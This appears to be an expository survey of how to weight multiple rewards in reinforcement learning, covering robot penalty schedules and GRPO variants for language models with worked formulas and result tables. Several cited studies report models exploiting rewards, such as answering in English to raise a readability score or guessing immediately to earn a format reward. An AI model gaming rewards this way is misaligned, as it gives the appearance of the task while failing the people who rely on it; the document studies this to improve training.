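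The SafeLife results suggest that raising the penalty slowly during training won't always be enough. Wainwright and Eckersley did this, and agents with large final penalties still drifted towards inaction. The increase may have come too early, or the agents may never have become skilled enough to earn more reward by acting than they lost in penalties.

### Seeing which term drives the decisions

A designer who sees a motionless robot needs to know which term is holding it back. In 2022, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed a way to find out. With value decomposition, the network learns a separate Q-value (estimated return) for each reward term, and the policy trains on their weighted sum:

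$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\,Q_i(s,a)$$

To measure a term's influence, the software asks how the preferred change of action would differ without that term. With continuous actions, that change follows the slope of $Q$ with respect to the action. Removing term $i$ removes its share of the slope, so for a positive weight the influence is

$$I_i = \lVert \nabla_a Q - \nabla_a (Q - w_i Q_i) \rVert = w_i\,\lVert \nabla_a Q_i \rVert$$

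A term's fractional influence is its influence divided by the total influence of all terms. A term can contribute a large return and still have almost no influence if the robot will receive that return whatever it does. If one term contributes 100 with a slope of 0.1 and another contributes 5 with a slope of 2, the smaller term has 95% of the influence.

MacGlashan and colleagues applied this to Bipedal Walker Hardcore, in which a two-legged robot crosses an obstacle course. The robot is rewarded for moving forward and penalised for falling. Early in training, the falling penalty had more influence than the forward reward, and its estimates of forward reward were close to zero, so the robot did not move. As the robot improved, the forward reward became more influential than the penalty. The explanation above predicts this pattern.

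They then raised the weight on the penalty for falling from 0.01 to 1 over the course of training. Across ten runs, the robots made significantly more forward progress in the first 200,000 updates than with a constant weight. Robots trained with a constant weight also learned good policies eventually, so here the penalty delayed learning but didn't prevent it.

A reward term's influence can also vary within a single episode, which an average over the episode would hide. In one example, the forward reward drove most of a walker's decisions, but the falling penalty briefly dominated when the walker risked falling into a pit.

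The method works only for rewards that are sums, and suits algorithms that learn Q-values. The estimates can be wrong, and they describe only the current policy. A designer can use them to find a suspect term, but has to retrain the robot to see how it would behave with different weights.

### Learning the task first

If early penalties cause the inactivity, withholding them until the robot has learned the task should prevent it. Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, tested this with a two-stage reward curriculum. They write the reward as

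$$r_w = (1-w)\,r_{\text{base}} + w\,r_{\text{aux}}$$

where the base reward covers the task and the auxiliary reward covers qualities such as smooth movement. A weight of 0.25 therefore gives the auxiliary reward a third of the base reward's multiplier, and a weight of 0.75 gives it three times as much.

1. The robot trains with $w = 0$ until its base reward has clearly improved on random behaviour and then levelled off.
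2. The software raises $w$ in a straight line to its target over 200,000 steps.
3. It stores both rewards with every past experience, so it can recompute the total at the new weight and keep using old data.

The experiments compared this curriculum with training on the full reward from the start, using two standard algorithms and three random seeds. They covered 12 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite with a penalty on large actions, four robot-arm tasks from ManiSkill3 with penalties on effort and jerky movement, and a mobile robot that had to reach a goal smoothly at a set speed while staying near a planned path.

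| Tasks | Target weight | Measure | Full reward from the start | Task first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control Suite | 0.5 | Base reward | 0.419 | 0.594 |
| Robot arm | 0.25 | Success rate | 62.1% | 97.6% |
| Mobile robot | 0.25 to 0.75 | Success rate | 52.4% | 65.8% |

The full reward, which both groups were trying to maximise by the end, is a better basis for comparison than task performance, because a robot that ignored the auxiliary terms might also perform the task better. On the Control Suite, the full reward rose from 0.637 with direct training to 0.690 in the other group. On finger-spin, one of the suite's tasks, it rose from 0.44 to 0.83 with one algorithm and from 0.46 to 0.77 with the other. Direct training did not produce the much better policy that was possible under the same reward, which supports the beginner explanation for these tasks.

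The curriculum's benefit was uneven. On the robot arm, the average full reward rose from 0.282 to 0.349, but nearly all of the gain came from PullCubeTool, where the arm must pull a cube with a tool. The reward fell slightly on two of the other three tasks and rose on the third. On finger-turn-easy in the Control Suite, the curriculum reduced the full reward from 0.71 to 0.65 with one algorithm and from 0.56 to 0.49 with the other.

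At a weight of 0.75, the success rate on the robot arm was close to zero with or without the curriculum. Learning the task first evidently didn't help the robots keep doing it once the auxiliary terms reached full strength. One possible reason is that 0.75 is above a critical weight past which inactivity is the best policy, regardless of training order.

The mobile robot shows this limit more clearly. Freitag and colleagues kept its reward of 10 for reaching the goal outside the weighted sum. When they put it inside and set the target weight to 0.5, the second stage halved the goal reward, and one of the algorithms did better by pursuing only the auxiliary terms.

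The researchers also scaled the mobile robot's auxiliary terms to run from −1 to 1 instead of −1 to 0, so that the robot wouldn't learn to crash immediately to escape the penalties. This created a mild incentive to prolong the task. One algorithm earned slightly more reward without the curriculum than with it by making smaller movements and taking longer to finish.

The exact timing mattered little. Switching after 250,000 steps was worse than switching later, but still better than no curriculum. An immediate change of weight did nearly as well as a gradual one. Starting the second stage with a fresh network or no stored experience made training less stable for a while, but final performance was similar. The most important factor was giving the robot enough time to learn the task before the penalties took effect.

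### Adjusting the weights throughout training

In *Reward Training Wheels*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) use a second learning system, the "teacher", to choose the weights. The teacher takes the recent weights and the robot's recent rewards as input and sets a new weight between 0 and 1 for each auxiliary term. Its own reward comes only from the robot's main objective, while the robot trains on the main objective plus the weighted auxiliary terms.

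They compared the teacher with fixed weights chosen by experts and with weights that changed at random:

| Task | Expert weights | Random weights | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through narrow spaces, success | 80.3% | 76.2% | 82.7% |
| Crossing rough terrain, success | 34.4% | 12.2% | 76.7% |

The gain in narrow spaces is small, about the size of the spread between runs. On rough terrain, the teacher more than doubled the success rate. A physical model vehicle crossed a rock course in five out of five trials with the teacher's policy, two out of five with the expert weights and one out of five with the random ones. Changing the weights was not enough by itself, since changing them at random did worse than leaving them unchanged.

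On rough terrain, the extra rewards didn't disappear as the robot improved, although the name suggests they would. The weight for progress towards the goal fell from 0.45 to 0.32, while the weights for speed and for avoiding stalls rose from just over 0.5 to 0.65. The penalty for tilting rose from 0.47 to 0.55 and then fell to 0.42. These changes are small compared with the hundredfold increase in MacGlashan and colleagues' schedule.

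Wang and colleagues didn't report a run with the weights fixed at the teacher's final or average values, so the teacher may have helped either by changing the weights at the right times or just by finding better weights than the experts did. The curriculum study separates these possibilities more clearly because both of its groups end with the same reward.

Like BARFI, the teacher optimises only the main objective, so it has no incentive to preserve stability for its own sake. Its vehicle tilted slightly more than the one with expert weights in simulation, but less in the physical trials.

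### Tuning by trial and error

Designers have usually dealt with this sensitivity by adjusting the reward until the agent behaves as intended. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, and all eight groups that described their design process to them had tuned their rewards this way. This catches obvious failures, such as Randløv and Alstrøm's simulated bicycle riding in circles in 1998. Knox and colleagues found no loopholes as obvious as that one, perhaps because trial and error had already removed them.

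Knox and colleagues found less visible flaws by comparing a car that stays parked with one that drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine reward functions they could evaluate, seven gave the crash a higher score.

The researchers then asked how often a car could crash before parking became the better choice. If parking scores 0, a completed trip scores 1 and a crash scores −9, driving is better than parking as long as fewer than one trip in ten ends in a crash. Requiring a million completed trips per crash would take a penalty of a million. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than the researchers' estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, although one of the rewards was for a racing game. A penalty large enough to require safe driving is also the most likely to teach an agent that is still learning to drive not to move, so they proposed raising it gradually.

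Trial and error can also fit a reward too closely to one training setup. Booth, Knox and colleagues tested this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), using a small grid world where an agent must stay fed but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. They considered 5,196 reward functions, each assigning different values to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. When they changed the discount factor, the learning rate or the algorithm, the new ranking of the rewards was largely uncorrelated with the old one. A weight that works well in one experiment may therefore work poorly in another, even for the same task.

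Booth and colleagues also asked 30 experts to design a reward for this world and choose an algorithm to go with it. In 68% of cases, the expert overfitted the reward to their training choices, and in 53% the policy that earned the most reward didn't perform the intended task. The experts tended to judge how good each situation was in isolation, whereas the algorithm adds up rewards over time. For example, if being hungry but not thirsty earns as much reward as being fed, the best policy is to stay by the water and keep drinking.

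## Why can one reward drive the updates when the weights are equal?

In language-model training with GRPO, a reward can dominate because it varies more than the others within a group of responses. A reward that is nearly the same for every response has little effect on the advantages, even if the designer considers it important.

### How a reward's spread sets its influence

Ichihara and colleagues express this as a formula. Let $\sigma_i$ be the standard deviation of reward $i$ across responses to one prompt, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the total. The advantage is the total minus its mean, divided by $\sigma$, so its own standard deviation is 1. Its correlation with reward $i$ is

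$$\text{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i}\text{Cov}(R_i,R_j)}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

If the rewards are unrelated, their covariances are zero and each reward's correlation with the total is $\sigma_i/\sigma$. For example, if two such rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2+5^2}=5.10$, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Squaring them shows that the first reward accounts for 4% of the variation in the advantage and the second for 96%.

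A weight multiplies a reward's standard deviation, so the reward's influence depends on the product of the two. In this example, the first reward would need a weight of 5 to have as much influence as the second.

If the two rewards conflict, training can favour responses that score lower on the first. With these standard deviations, this happens whenever the correlation between the rewards is below −0.2. At −0.5, for example, the first reward's correlation with the advantage is −0.33.

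The formula shows which rewards the advantages follow, but the policy does not always learn those rewards. Random noise also raises a reward's standard deviation, but its effect on the policy averages out over many updates. It still enlarges the divisor, which shrinks the contribution of every other reward. Ichihara and colleagues tested this with a policy choosing among 50 options. The noise in its three rewards had standard deviations of about 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, even though all three agreed on average about which options were best.

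### Pass/fail rewards

Many language-model rewards are 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If a response passes with probability $p$, the reward's standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half the responses pass and falls to zero when all pass or all fail.

Suppose half of a model's responses are short enough, but only 2% are correct. The standard deviations are 0.50 for length and 0.14 for correctness, so length outweighs correctness by about 3.6 to 1 at equal weights. Multiplying correctness by 3.6 would balance the two only at this stage of training. If the model later gets 20% of its answers right and keeps 95% of them short, the standard deviations become 0.40 for correctness and 0.22 for length, and correctness outweighs length even at equal weights.

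In practice, groups are small. With 16 responses per group and a 2% success rate, about 72% of groups contain no correct answer, so only length affects the update in those groups.

### Translations that stopped being Japanese

The earlier translation experiment, in which a Llama model started answering in English, fits this explanation. Before training, the model's readability scores varied 2.4 to 3.4 times as much as its accuracy scores, depending on the type of text. Those figures measure variation across source texts, whereas GRPO compares responses to the same prompt. However, Ichihara and colleagues also saw a consistently larger spread in readability while training another model, Sarashina.

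Their remedy, MO-GRPO, uses decoupled normalisation, which puts each reward on the same scale before adding them:

$$A = \sum_k \frac{r_k - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

With $K$ unrelated rewards, each reward has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with this advantage, or 0.71 when $K = 2$. The table compares the two methods, and its last column shows how often a language-model judge preferred the trained model's translation to the untrained model's.

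| Model | Training | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | none | 0.66 | 0.70 | – |
| Sarashina | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | none | 0.67 | 0.66 | – |
| Qwen | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| Qwen | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Llama | none | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
| Llama | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

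The researchers also trained Sarashina with the accuracy reward alone, and it reached an accuracy of 0.70. Compared with that run, adding the readability reward lowered accuracy by 0.08 under GRPO and by 0.01 under MO-GRPO. The definition of domination requires this comparison, and the result is in the same direction as the Llama result.

In English-to-Chinese translation, GRPO raised the share of Llama outputs that weren't in Chinese from 14.7% to 68.7%, compared with 5.6% under MO-GRPO. A large penalty for answering in the wrong language cut GRPO's share to 1.2%, and the judge then rated the two methods similarly, at 71.5% and 74.0%. The penalty fixed most of the problem, but someone first had to notice that the reward favored answers in the wrong language.

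Two further results limit the case for per-group normalisation. On a larger, 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, ordinary GRPO improved readability without lowering accuracy. The model also didn't exploit the readability reward when the researchers measured each reward's mean and standard deviation once, before training, and normalised with those fixed values. Putting the rewards on comparable scales seems to be what matters.

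### How large a gap is enough?

*AeSlides* (Pan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to lay out presentation slides, using four rewards for the slide's proportions, empty space, overlapping elements and visual balance. The paper also simulated groups of eight responses with four rewards, increasing the standard deviation of only one. Once that standard deviation was roughly three times as large as the others, that reward dominated the advantage.

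The formula gives a similar answer. If four rewards are uncorrelated, and three have a standard deviation of 1 while the fourth has a standard deviation of 3, the fourth has a correlation of $3/\sqrt{12}=0.87$ with the advantage and accounts for 75% of its variation. Dominance has no sharp threshold, but a threefold gap can arise by accident, as it did with the readability scores.

The real training runs tested two ways of preventing this: decoupling the normalisation and reshaping each raw measurement into a smooth score between 0 and 1. With neither, visual balance improved more than in the full method, but empty space and overlaps became worse than in the untrained model. The overlap score, where lower is better, rose from 0.126 to 0.144. It was 0.136 with decoupling alone, 0.087 with reshaping alone and 0.072 with both, so reshaping mattered more than decoupling for overlaps. Human raters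 preferred the combination, giving it 3.56 out of 5, compared with 3.44 for reshaping alone and 3.31 for the untrained model.

### Different responses with the same advantage

GRPO also loses information when it adds the rewards before normalising, which Liu and colleagues call reward collapse. With two responses and two pass/fail rewards, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 if the first response fails both checks and the second passes one. The advantages don't change if the second response passes both, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in size.

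Different combinations can also have the same total. Suppose the model writes 16 responses to a hard problem. One is correct but too long, eight are wrong but short enough, and seven are wrong and too long. The table shows their advantages when both rewards have a weight of 1. (These figures, and those in the examples below, divide by $G$ when computing the standard deviation.)

| Response | Number | Total reward | GRPO | Decoupled |
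|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, too long | 1 | 1 | +0.88 | +2.87 |
| Wrong, short enough | 8 | 1 | +0.88 | +0.74 |
| Wrong, too long | 7 | 0 | −1.13 | −1.26 |

Under GRPO, the one correct answer gets the same advantage as each of eight wrong ones. Decoupling the rewards gives it nearly four times their advantage, because success on a check that almost every response fails is far above the average.

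Decoupling can't separate every combination of rewards. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the first two of three responses pass one check and only the third passes the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero. Each response's two normalised scores are equal and opposite, so the combined advantages are still zero after decoupling, although Liu and colleagues argue that it restores a signal here.

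### GDPO on tool calling

GDPO, the method Liu and colleagues published in January 2026, works in three steps.

1. It normalises each reward within the group.
2. It multiplies the normalised rewards by any weights and adds them.
3. It normalises the results across the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

They tested it on the tool-calling task described earlier, where the format reward is 0 or 1 and the correctness reward ranges from −3 to 3. The table gives averages over five runs.

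| Model | Training | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | none | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| Qwen 1.5B | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| Qwen 1.5B | GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| Qwen 1.5B | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen 3B | none | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| Qwen 3B | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| Qwen 3B | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO's gains over GRPO are modest. The difference between GRPO with and without the division by the standard deviation is much larger. Liu and colleagues attribute the 0% format compliance to unstable training, but the scales of the two rewards may explain it more specifically.

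Removing the division doesn't change the balance between the rewards within a group, since it multiplies all the advantages by the same number, but it does change the balance between groups. For example, suppose only format varies in one group and only correctness varies in another, and in each group half the responses get the lowest score and half get the highest. The advantages are ±1 in both groups with the division, but ±0.5 in the format group and ±3 in the correctness group without it. The prompts from which the model could learn format therefore count for a sixth as much as those from which it could learn correctness.

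Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, ran the comparison missing from that experiment by training other Qwen models on the same kind of task without the format reward. Format compliance stayed at about 5.6% in a 3-billion-parameter model and 0% in a 7-billion-parameter one. This supports the view that the format reward was neglected in the run without the division.

Other groups have found mixed results when comparing GDPO with GRPO. In Jiang and colleagues' runs, GDPO raised tool-calling accuracy by almost two percentage points at both model sizes, but at 7 billion parameters format compliance fell from 76.4% to 68.1%. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) found that GDPO raised tool-calling accuracy from 32.6% to 33.8% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model but lowered it from 36.3% to 35.6% in a 3-billion-parameter one.

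### When a nearly satisfied reward takes over

Normalisation helps a rare correct answer, but it also magnifies a rare failure on a minor requirement. If 15 of 16 responses have the right format, the one failure gets a normalised format score of −3.87, while the others get +0.26 each.

Suppose half the responses are correct and the badly formatted one is among them. Its decoupled advantage is $1-3.87=-2.87$, while a wrong answer in the right format gets $-1+0.26=-0.74$. Training therefore pushes nearly four times as hard against the correct, badly formatted answer as against a wrong, well-formatted one. That may be reasonable if other software can't read a badly formatted answer, but not if the format is only a matter of style.

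Under ordinary GRPO with the tool-calling rewards, where correctness runs from −3 to 3, the same correct but badly formatted response would instead have a total reward of 3 and an advantage of +0.70. The wider scale gave correctness priority, whether or not the designer intended this. Decoupling removes this priority because rescaling a reward, for example by multiplying it by ten, does not change its normalised scores.

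The designer can restore correctness's priority by giving it a larger weight after normalisation. In this example, the weight would have to exceed 3.87 before the correct answer got a positive advantage, and that threshold changes with the pass rates. Larger weights can also backfire. In the workflow-model run that collapsed, the 3:1:1 weighting in favour of syntax lowered the other two scores as well.

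Giving conflicting rewards equal influence can also leave a model almost unchanged. Ichihara and colleagues trained a Qwen model to follow instructions, using one reward for quality, which tended to favour long answers, and another for staying near a reference length. GRPO raised the quality score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered the length score from 0.42 to 0.36. With MO-GRPO, which gives the rewards equal influence, quality ended at 5.51 and length at 0.44. The researchers think a model should stay close to the original when two important rewards conflict, but they acknowledge that equal weighting can be a problem when one reward matters more, such as safety over style. A designer who mainly wanted higher quality would consider the quality reward neglected.

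GDPO's worst results come from Jiang and colleagues' mathematics experiments. They trained two Qwen models on accuracy and on staying within a length limit, weighting the two rewards equally. The table gives averages over five benchmarks.

| Training | 4B accuracy | 4B within limit | 8B accuracy | 8B within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 90.4% | 33.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy reward only | 39.9% | 77.8% | 52.6% | 63.5% |
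| Both rewards, GRPO | 39.0% | 96.4% | 46.3% | 98.7% |
| Both, decoupled, no batch step | 38.8% | 96.2% | 45.4% | 98.8% |
| Both rewards, GDPO | 13.4% | 97.8% | 14.7% | 100.0% |

Under GDPO, both models almost always met the length limit but answered far fewer problems correctly than before training, so the length reward dominated by the definition used here. Normalising each reward separately can't alone explain this, because runs that did so without GDPO's final batch step did about as well as ordinary GRPO. The cause must be the batch step or some other detail of the GDPO runs. By contrast, Liu and colleagues report that removing the batch step occasionally prevented training from converging in their tests, and that GDPO generally beat GRPO on mathematics.

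### Changing only the size of the update

Jiang and colleagues' own method, DVAO, starts from decoupled scores but gives more weight to rewards with a larger standard deviation. They treat high variance as a sign that a reward has more to teach, whereas Ichihara and colleagues treat it as the cause of domination. The combined advantage is

$$A = \sum_k \frac{w_k\sigma_k}{\sum_l w_l\sigma_l}\cdot\frac{r_k-\text{mean}(r_k)}{\sigma_k} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,(r_k-\text{mean}(r_k))}{\sum_l w_l\sigma_l}$$

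The standard deviations in the numerator cancel, leaving the same weighted sum that ordinary GRPO uses. The two methods differ only in the divisor, which is the standard deviation of the total reward in GRPO and the sum of the separate standard deviations in DVAO. Within any group, each response therefore has the same rank and the same advantage sign under both methods, and each reward has the same correlation with the advantage. If length outweighs correctness by 3.6 to 1 under GRPO, it still does under DVAO.

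DVAO changes how much each prompt counts. For two rewards with equal weighted standard deviations, its advantages are 71% as large as GRPO's when the rewards are uncorrelated, and half as large when their correlation is −0.5. DVAO therefore makes smaller updates on prompts where the rewards conflict. This could make training more stable, but it can't correct an imbalance between the rewards on a single prompt.

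DVAO nevertheless did better than GRPO in Jiang and colleagues' tests. On the mathematics task above, it reached 42.2% accuracy with the smaller model and 47.5% with the larger one, and both stayed within the length limit 99.9% of the time. On tool calling with the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 51.0% to 56.7% and format compliance from 60.5% to 76.7%. But training the larger mathematics model on accuracy alone gave 52.6%, so adding the length reward lowered accuracy by about five points even under DVAO.

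*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) also changes only the divisor. It replaces the standard deviation of the total with the square root of the sum of all the correlations between rewards, including each reward's correlation of 1 with itself. The paper illustrates the reason with an example of four responses and three rewards. The first two rewards are almost perfectly correlated, but the third varies so much more that it supplies 91% of the variance in GRPO's divisor. The third reward's scale has no effect on CorrGRPO's divisor, but the reward is as large as before in the numerator, so it still largely determines which responses training favours.

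CorrGRPO does fix a different problem. When only one reward varies within a group, GRPO's division cancels that reward's weight. CorrGRPO divides by 1 in this case, so the weight still affects the update. In the earlier example of four wrong answers, two of them in the right format, the advantages would be ±0.25 at a format weight of 0.5 and ±0.005 at 0.01. But a reward on a small scale may then have too little effect, as the format reward did when Liu and colleagues removed the division.

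Hu and colleagues tested CorrGRPO on code generation with seven rewards, including checks that the code runs, runs quickly and passes its tests. The table gives the share of programs that passed their tests, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5B | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
| 3B | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7B | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

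CorrGRPO performed best at every model size, and GDPO performed nearly the same as GRPO except at the largest. CorrGRPO did not improve every reward. On the benchmark drawn from the same dataset as the training problems, the 7-billion-parameter model passed all tests on 24.1% of problems, up from 15.8% with GRPO, but the share of its programs that ran without errors fell from 85.5% to 80.7%.

### Giving more weight to what the model hasn't learned

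The most direct methods for handling nearly satisfied rewards reduce those rewards' weight as the model improves. An example from He and colleagues shows why this might help even when a reward isn't pass/fail. Four responses score within 0.05 of their average on a reward the model has mastered, and only the first does well on a second reward, which the model is still learning. Decoupling inflates the small differences in the first reward to as much as ±1.41, almost as large as the +1.73 the first response gets for succeeding on the second. A response that happened to score slightly higher on the mastered reward then outranks the one that succeeded on the other.

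Their method, SAW, weights each reward by its coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean, calculated over the whole batch. For a pass/fail reward, this is

$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

When SAW is combined with ordinary GRPO, a reward's influence depends on this weight times the reward's standard deviation. If every prompt has the same pass rate, the product is $1-p$, the failure rate. In the earlier example with a 50% pass rate for length and 2% for correctness, the influences are 0.50 and 0.98. Correctness now has about twice the influence of length, whereas before, length had 3.6 times the influence of correctness.

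But the coefficient of variation depends on where a scale starts. Adding 10 to every score leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged but makes the coefficient much smaller. He and colleagues shift rewards that can be negative so they start just above zero, and acknowledge that the offset affects the weights.

On tool calling, SAW with GRPO raised accuracy from 32.6% to 33.5% in the smaller model and from 36.27% to 36.35% in the larger one. With GDPO, it raised accuracy by 0.2 and 1.0 percentage points, respectively. SAW added less than 3% to training time, while a rival method that compares the updates each reward would produce added about 160% to 190%. This small increase in training time may be the stronger argument for SAW, because some of the accuracy gains are so small. He and colleagues tested SAW with only two rewards at a time.

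Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, measure progress more directly. They calculate how far each reward's batch average has risen from its minimum towards its maximum, as a fraction $s$ between 0 and 1. They then multiply its decoupled score by

$$w\,(1-s)^\gamma$$

where $\gamma$ sets how quickly the weight falls. At $\gamma=0$ the method is the same as GDPO.

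If the batch has the same pass rates as the group, 50% for correctness and 94% for format, then with $\gamma=1$ the correct answer with the wrong format gets $0.5\times 1=0.5$ from correctness and $0.0625\times(-3.87)=-0.24$ from format. Its advantage before the final batch normalisation is 0.26, instead of −2.87. The advantage is positive when $\gamma$ is above about 0.65.

Wang and colleagues compared this method with several others by training a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on correctness and length. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, the score on the hardest of them, and the average response length, with responses cut off at 4,096 tokens.

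| Training | Average accuracy | 2024 AIME | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 50.0% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 8.3% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 22.2% | 487 |
| DVAO | 40.0% | 11.1% | 508 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 25.6% | 855 |
| Saturation-aware, $\gamma=0.75$ | 49.9% | 28.3% | 856 |

The two methods that reduce the weight of satisfied rewards were the most accurate of those trained. Which of the two is better is less certain, since the 2.5-point gap between them is close to the variation between training runs. GDPO clearly beat GRPO here, unlike in Jiang and colleagues' mathematics experiments, and DVAO did worse than GDPO. The rankings evidently depend on the model, the length reward and other details of training.

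Only the saturation-aware method had a higher average than the untrained model, but it still lost more than 20 points on the AIME. All the trained models wrote much shorter answers, which probably hurts most on the hardest problems. Reweighting reduced the damage from the length reward but didn't remove it.

The method also assumes that a reward with a low average still has room to improve. A faulty reward that can never reach its maximum will keep a high weight long after the model has learned all it can from it. Wang and colleagues tested deliberately corrupted length rewards and confirmed that errors in the reward affect the results. The method doesn't guarantee that the model will keep meeting a requirement once it has met it. In a separate set of 15 benchmark comparisons with GDPO, the method was more accurate in 12 but broke the length limit more often in 10. Violations were still rare,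 at no more than 1.7% of responses.

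## Why are easy rewards learned first, and does paying them only on success help?

When one reward is much easier to earn than another, the model tends to learn the easy one first, and reducing that reward's weight may not change this. In the mathematics runs by Liu and colleagues described earlier, the length reward reached its maximum early while correctness dipped. Correctness dipped under both ordinary GRPO and GDPO, so GDPO's decoupled normalisation doesn't prevent the problem.

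The lasting harm was to performance on the hardest problems. The table shows accuracy on the 2024 AIME, with the share of answers over the length limit in brackets.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek 7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen 4B | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

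On the other four benchmarks, accuracy rose or fell by less than a point. The AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, but all six trained models scored below their starting point.

### How a head start grows

A simple model shows why the easy reward comes first. Suppose a policy has one adjustable parameter for each pass/fail reward, and a logistic function turns that parameter into the probability $p$ of earning the reward. The policy gradient for the parameter is $w\,p(1-p)$, where $w$ is the reward's weight. Since a change in the parameter moves $p$ by another factor of $p(1-p)$, the probability grows at a rate of

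$$\frac{dp}{dt} = w\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

When two rewards have equal weights, one that the policy earns half the time improves about 160 times as fast as one it earns 2% of the time. If half of the model's answers are short enough at the start and 2% are correct, only 2.7% are correct by the time 90% are short enough.

Halving the length weight changes that last figure to just 4%, but quartering it gives about 30%. Correctness improves faster as it rises, so a weight small enough to give it time to start improving makes a large difference, while a slightly larger weight makes almost none.

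Unlike the simple model, real models don't keep the two skills in separate parameters. A model can learn to write less on every problem at once, but it has to learn a different method for each kind of problem. Writing less can also directly make the answers worse. The simple model therefore probably understates the easy reward's advantage.

### Why smaller weights changed so little

Liu and colleagues tried the obvious fix, a lower weight on length, on the 7-billion-parameter model. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and trained with length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of AIME answers over the length limit stayed within 1.3 percentage points of its value at 1. It clearly rose under both training methods only at 0.25.

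Critical weights offer one explanation. Suppose the model solves a certain problem with probability $p_S$ if it keeps its answer short and $p_L$ if it goes over the limit. A short answer scores $p_S + w$ on average and a long one scores $p_L$, so a long answer is better only if

$$w < p_L - p_S$$

At a weight of 1, going over the limit never increases the expected reward, because the extra length can't raise the chance of success by more than 100 percentage points. At 0.5, it increases the expected reward only on problems where the extra length raises the chance of success by more than 50 points, and there may be few of those. A weight of 0.25 lowers the threshold to 25 points, which more problems meet. Group normalisation makes the actual effect more complicated, but this calculation shows that a weight of 0.5 is a very strong preference for brevity, even though it sounds mild.

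### Easy rewards that displaced the task

A format reward can have the same effect. In *FrameThinker*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions about long videos by requesting specific frames. When they included a format reward about as large as the accuracy reward, the model soon stopped requesting frames. It could reliably earn the format reward by answering immediately, even with a random guess, whereas a badly formed request earned nothing.

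Suppose a guess is right 25% of the time and always has the right format. An early attempt to request frames has the right format 60% of the time, and half of those correctly formatted attempts end in the right answer. With a format weight of $w$, guessing scores $0.25 + w$ on average and requesting frames scores $0.6\,(0.5+w) = 0.30 + 0.6w$, so guessing scores higher once $w$ exceeds 0.125. A format reward can therefore discourage a model early in training from the actions whose format it was meant to improve, just as an effort penalty can teach an untrained robot to stand still.

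He and colleagues dropped the format reward. Their software already ended any attempt that contained a malformed request, and the model could not then earn the accuracy reward, so that reward still encouraged correct formatting.

Length penalties can cause a more complete failure. In *Thinking Fast and Right*, Su and Cardie (2025) subtracted a fixed amount per token from a reward of 1 for a correct answer. For about 100 steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote shorter answers with only a small loss of accuracy. Then length and accuracy both fell sharply.

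Su and Cardie also tested a penalty that adapts to the model's accuracy, starting at 0.001 per token. At that rate, a correct answer of 5,000 tokens, roughly the model's initial average, scores $1 - 5 = -4$, and any answer of more than 1,000 tokens scores worse than writing nothing. The early improvement came from cutting padding, which did not reduce accuracy. Once the padding was gone, shorter answers still incurred a smaller penalty, but only the reasoning was left to cut. When the adaptive penalty fell too slowly from its starting value, the model collapsed in the same way.

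### What gating changes

Gating pays an auxiliary term only when, or in proportion to how far, the main objective is met. Let $c$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $a$ be 1 for an answer within the length limit. The sum and the gate are

$$R_{\text{sum}} = c + w\,a \qquad\qquad R_{\text{gate}} = c + w\,c\,a$$

With a weight of 1, they score the four kinds of answer as follows.

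| Answer | Sum | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct, long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, long | 0 | 0 |

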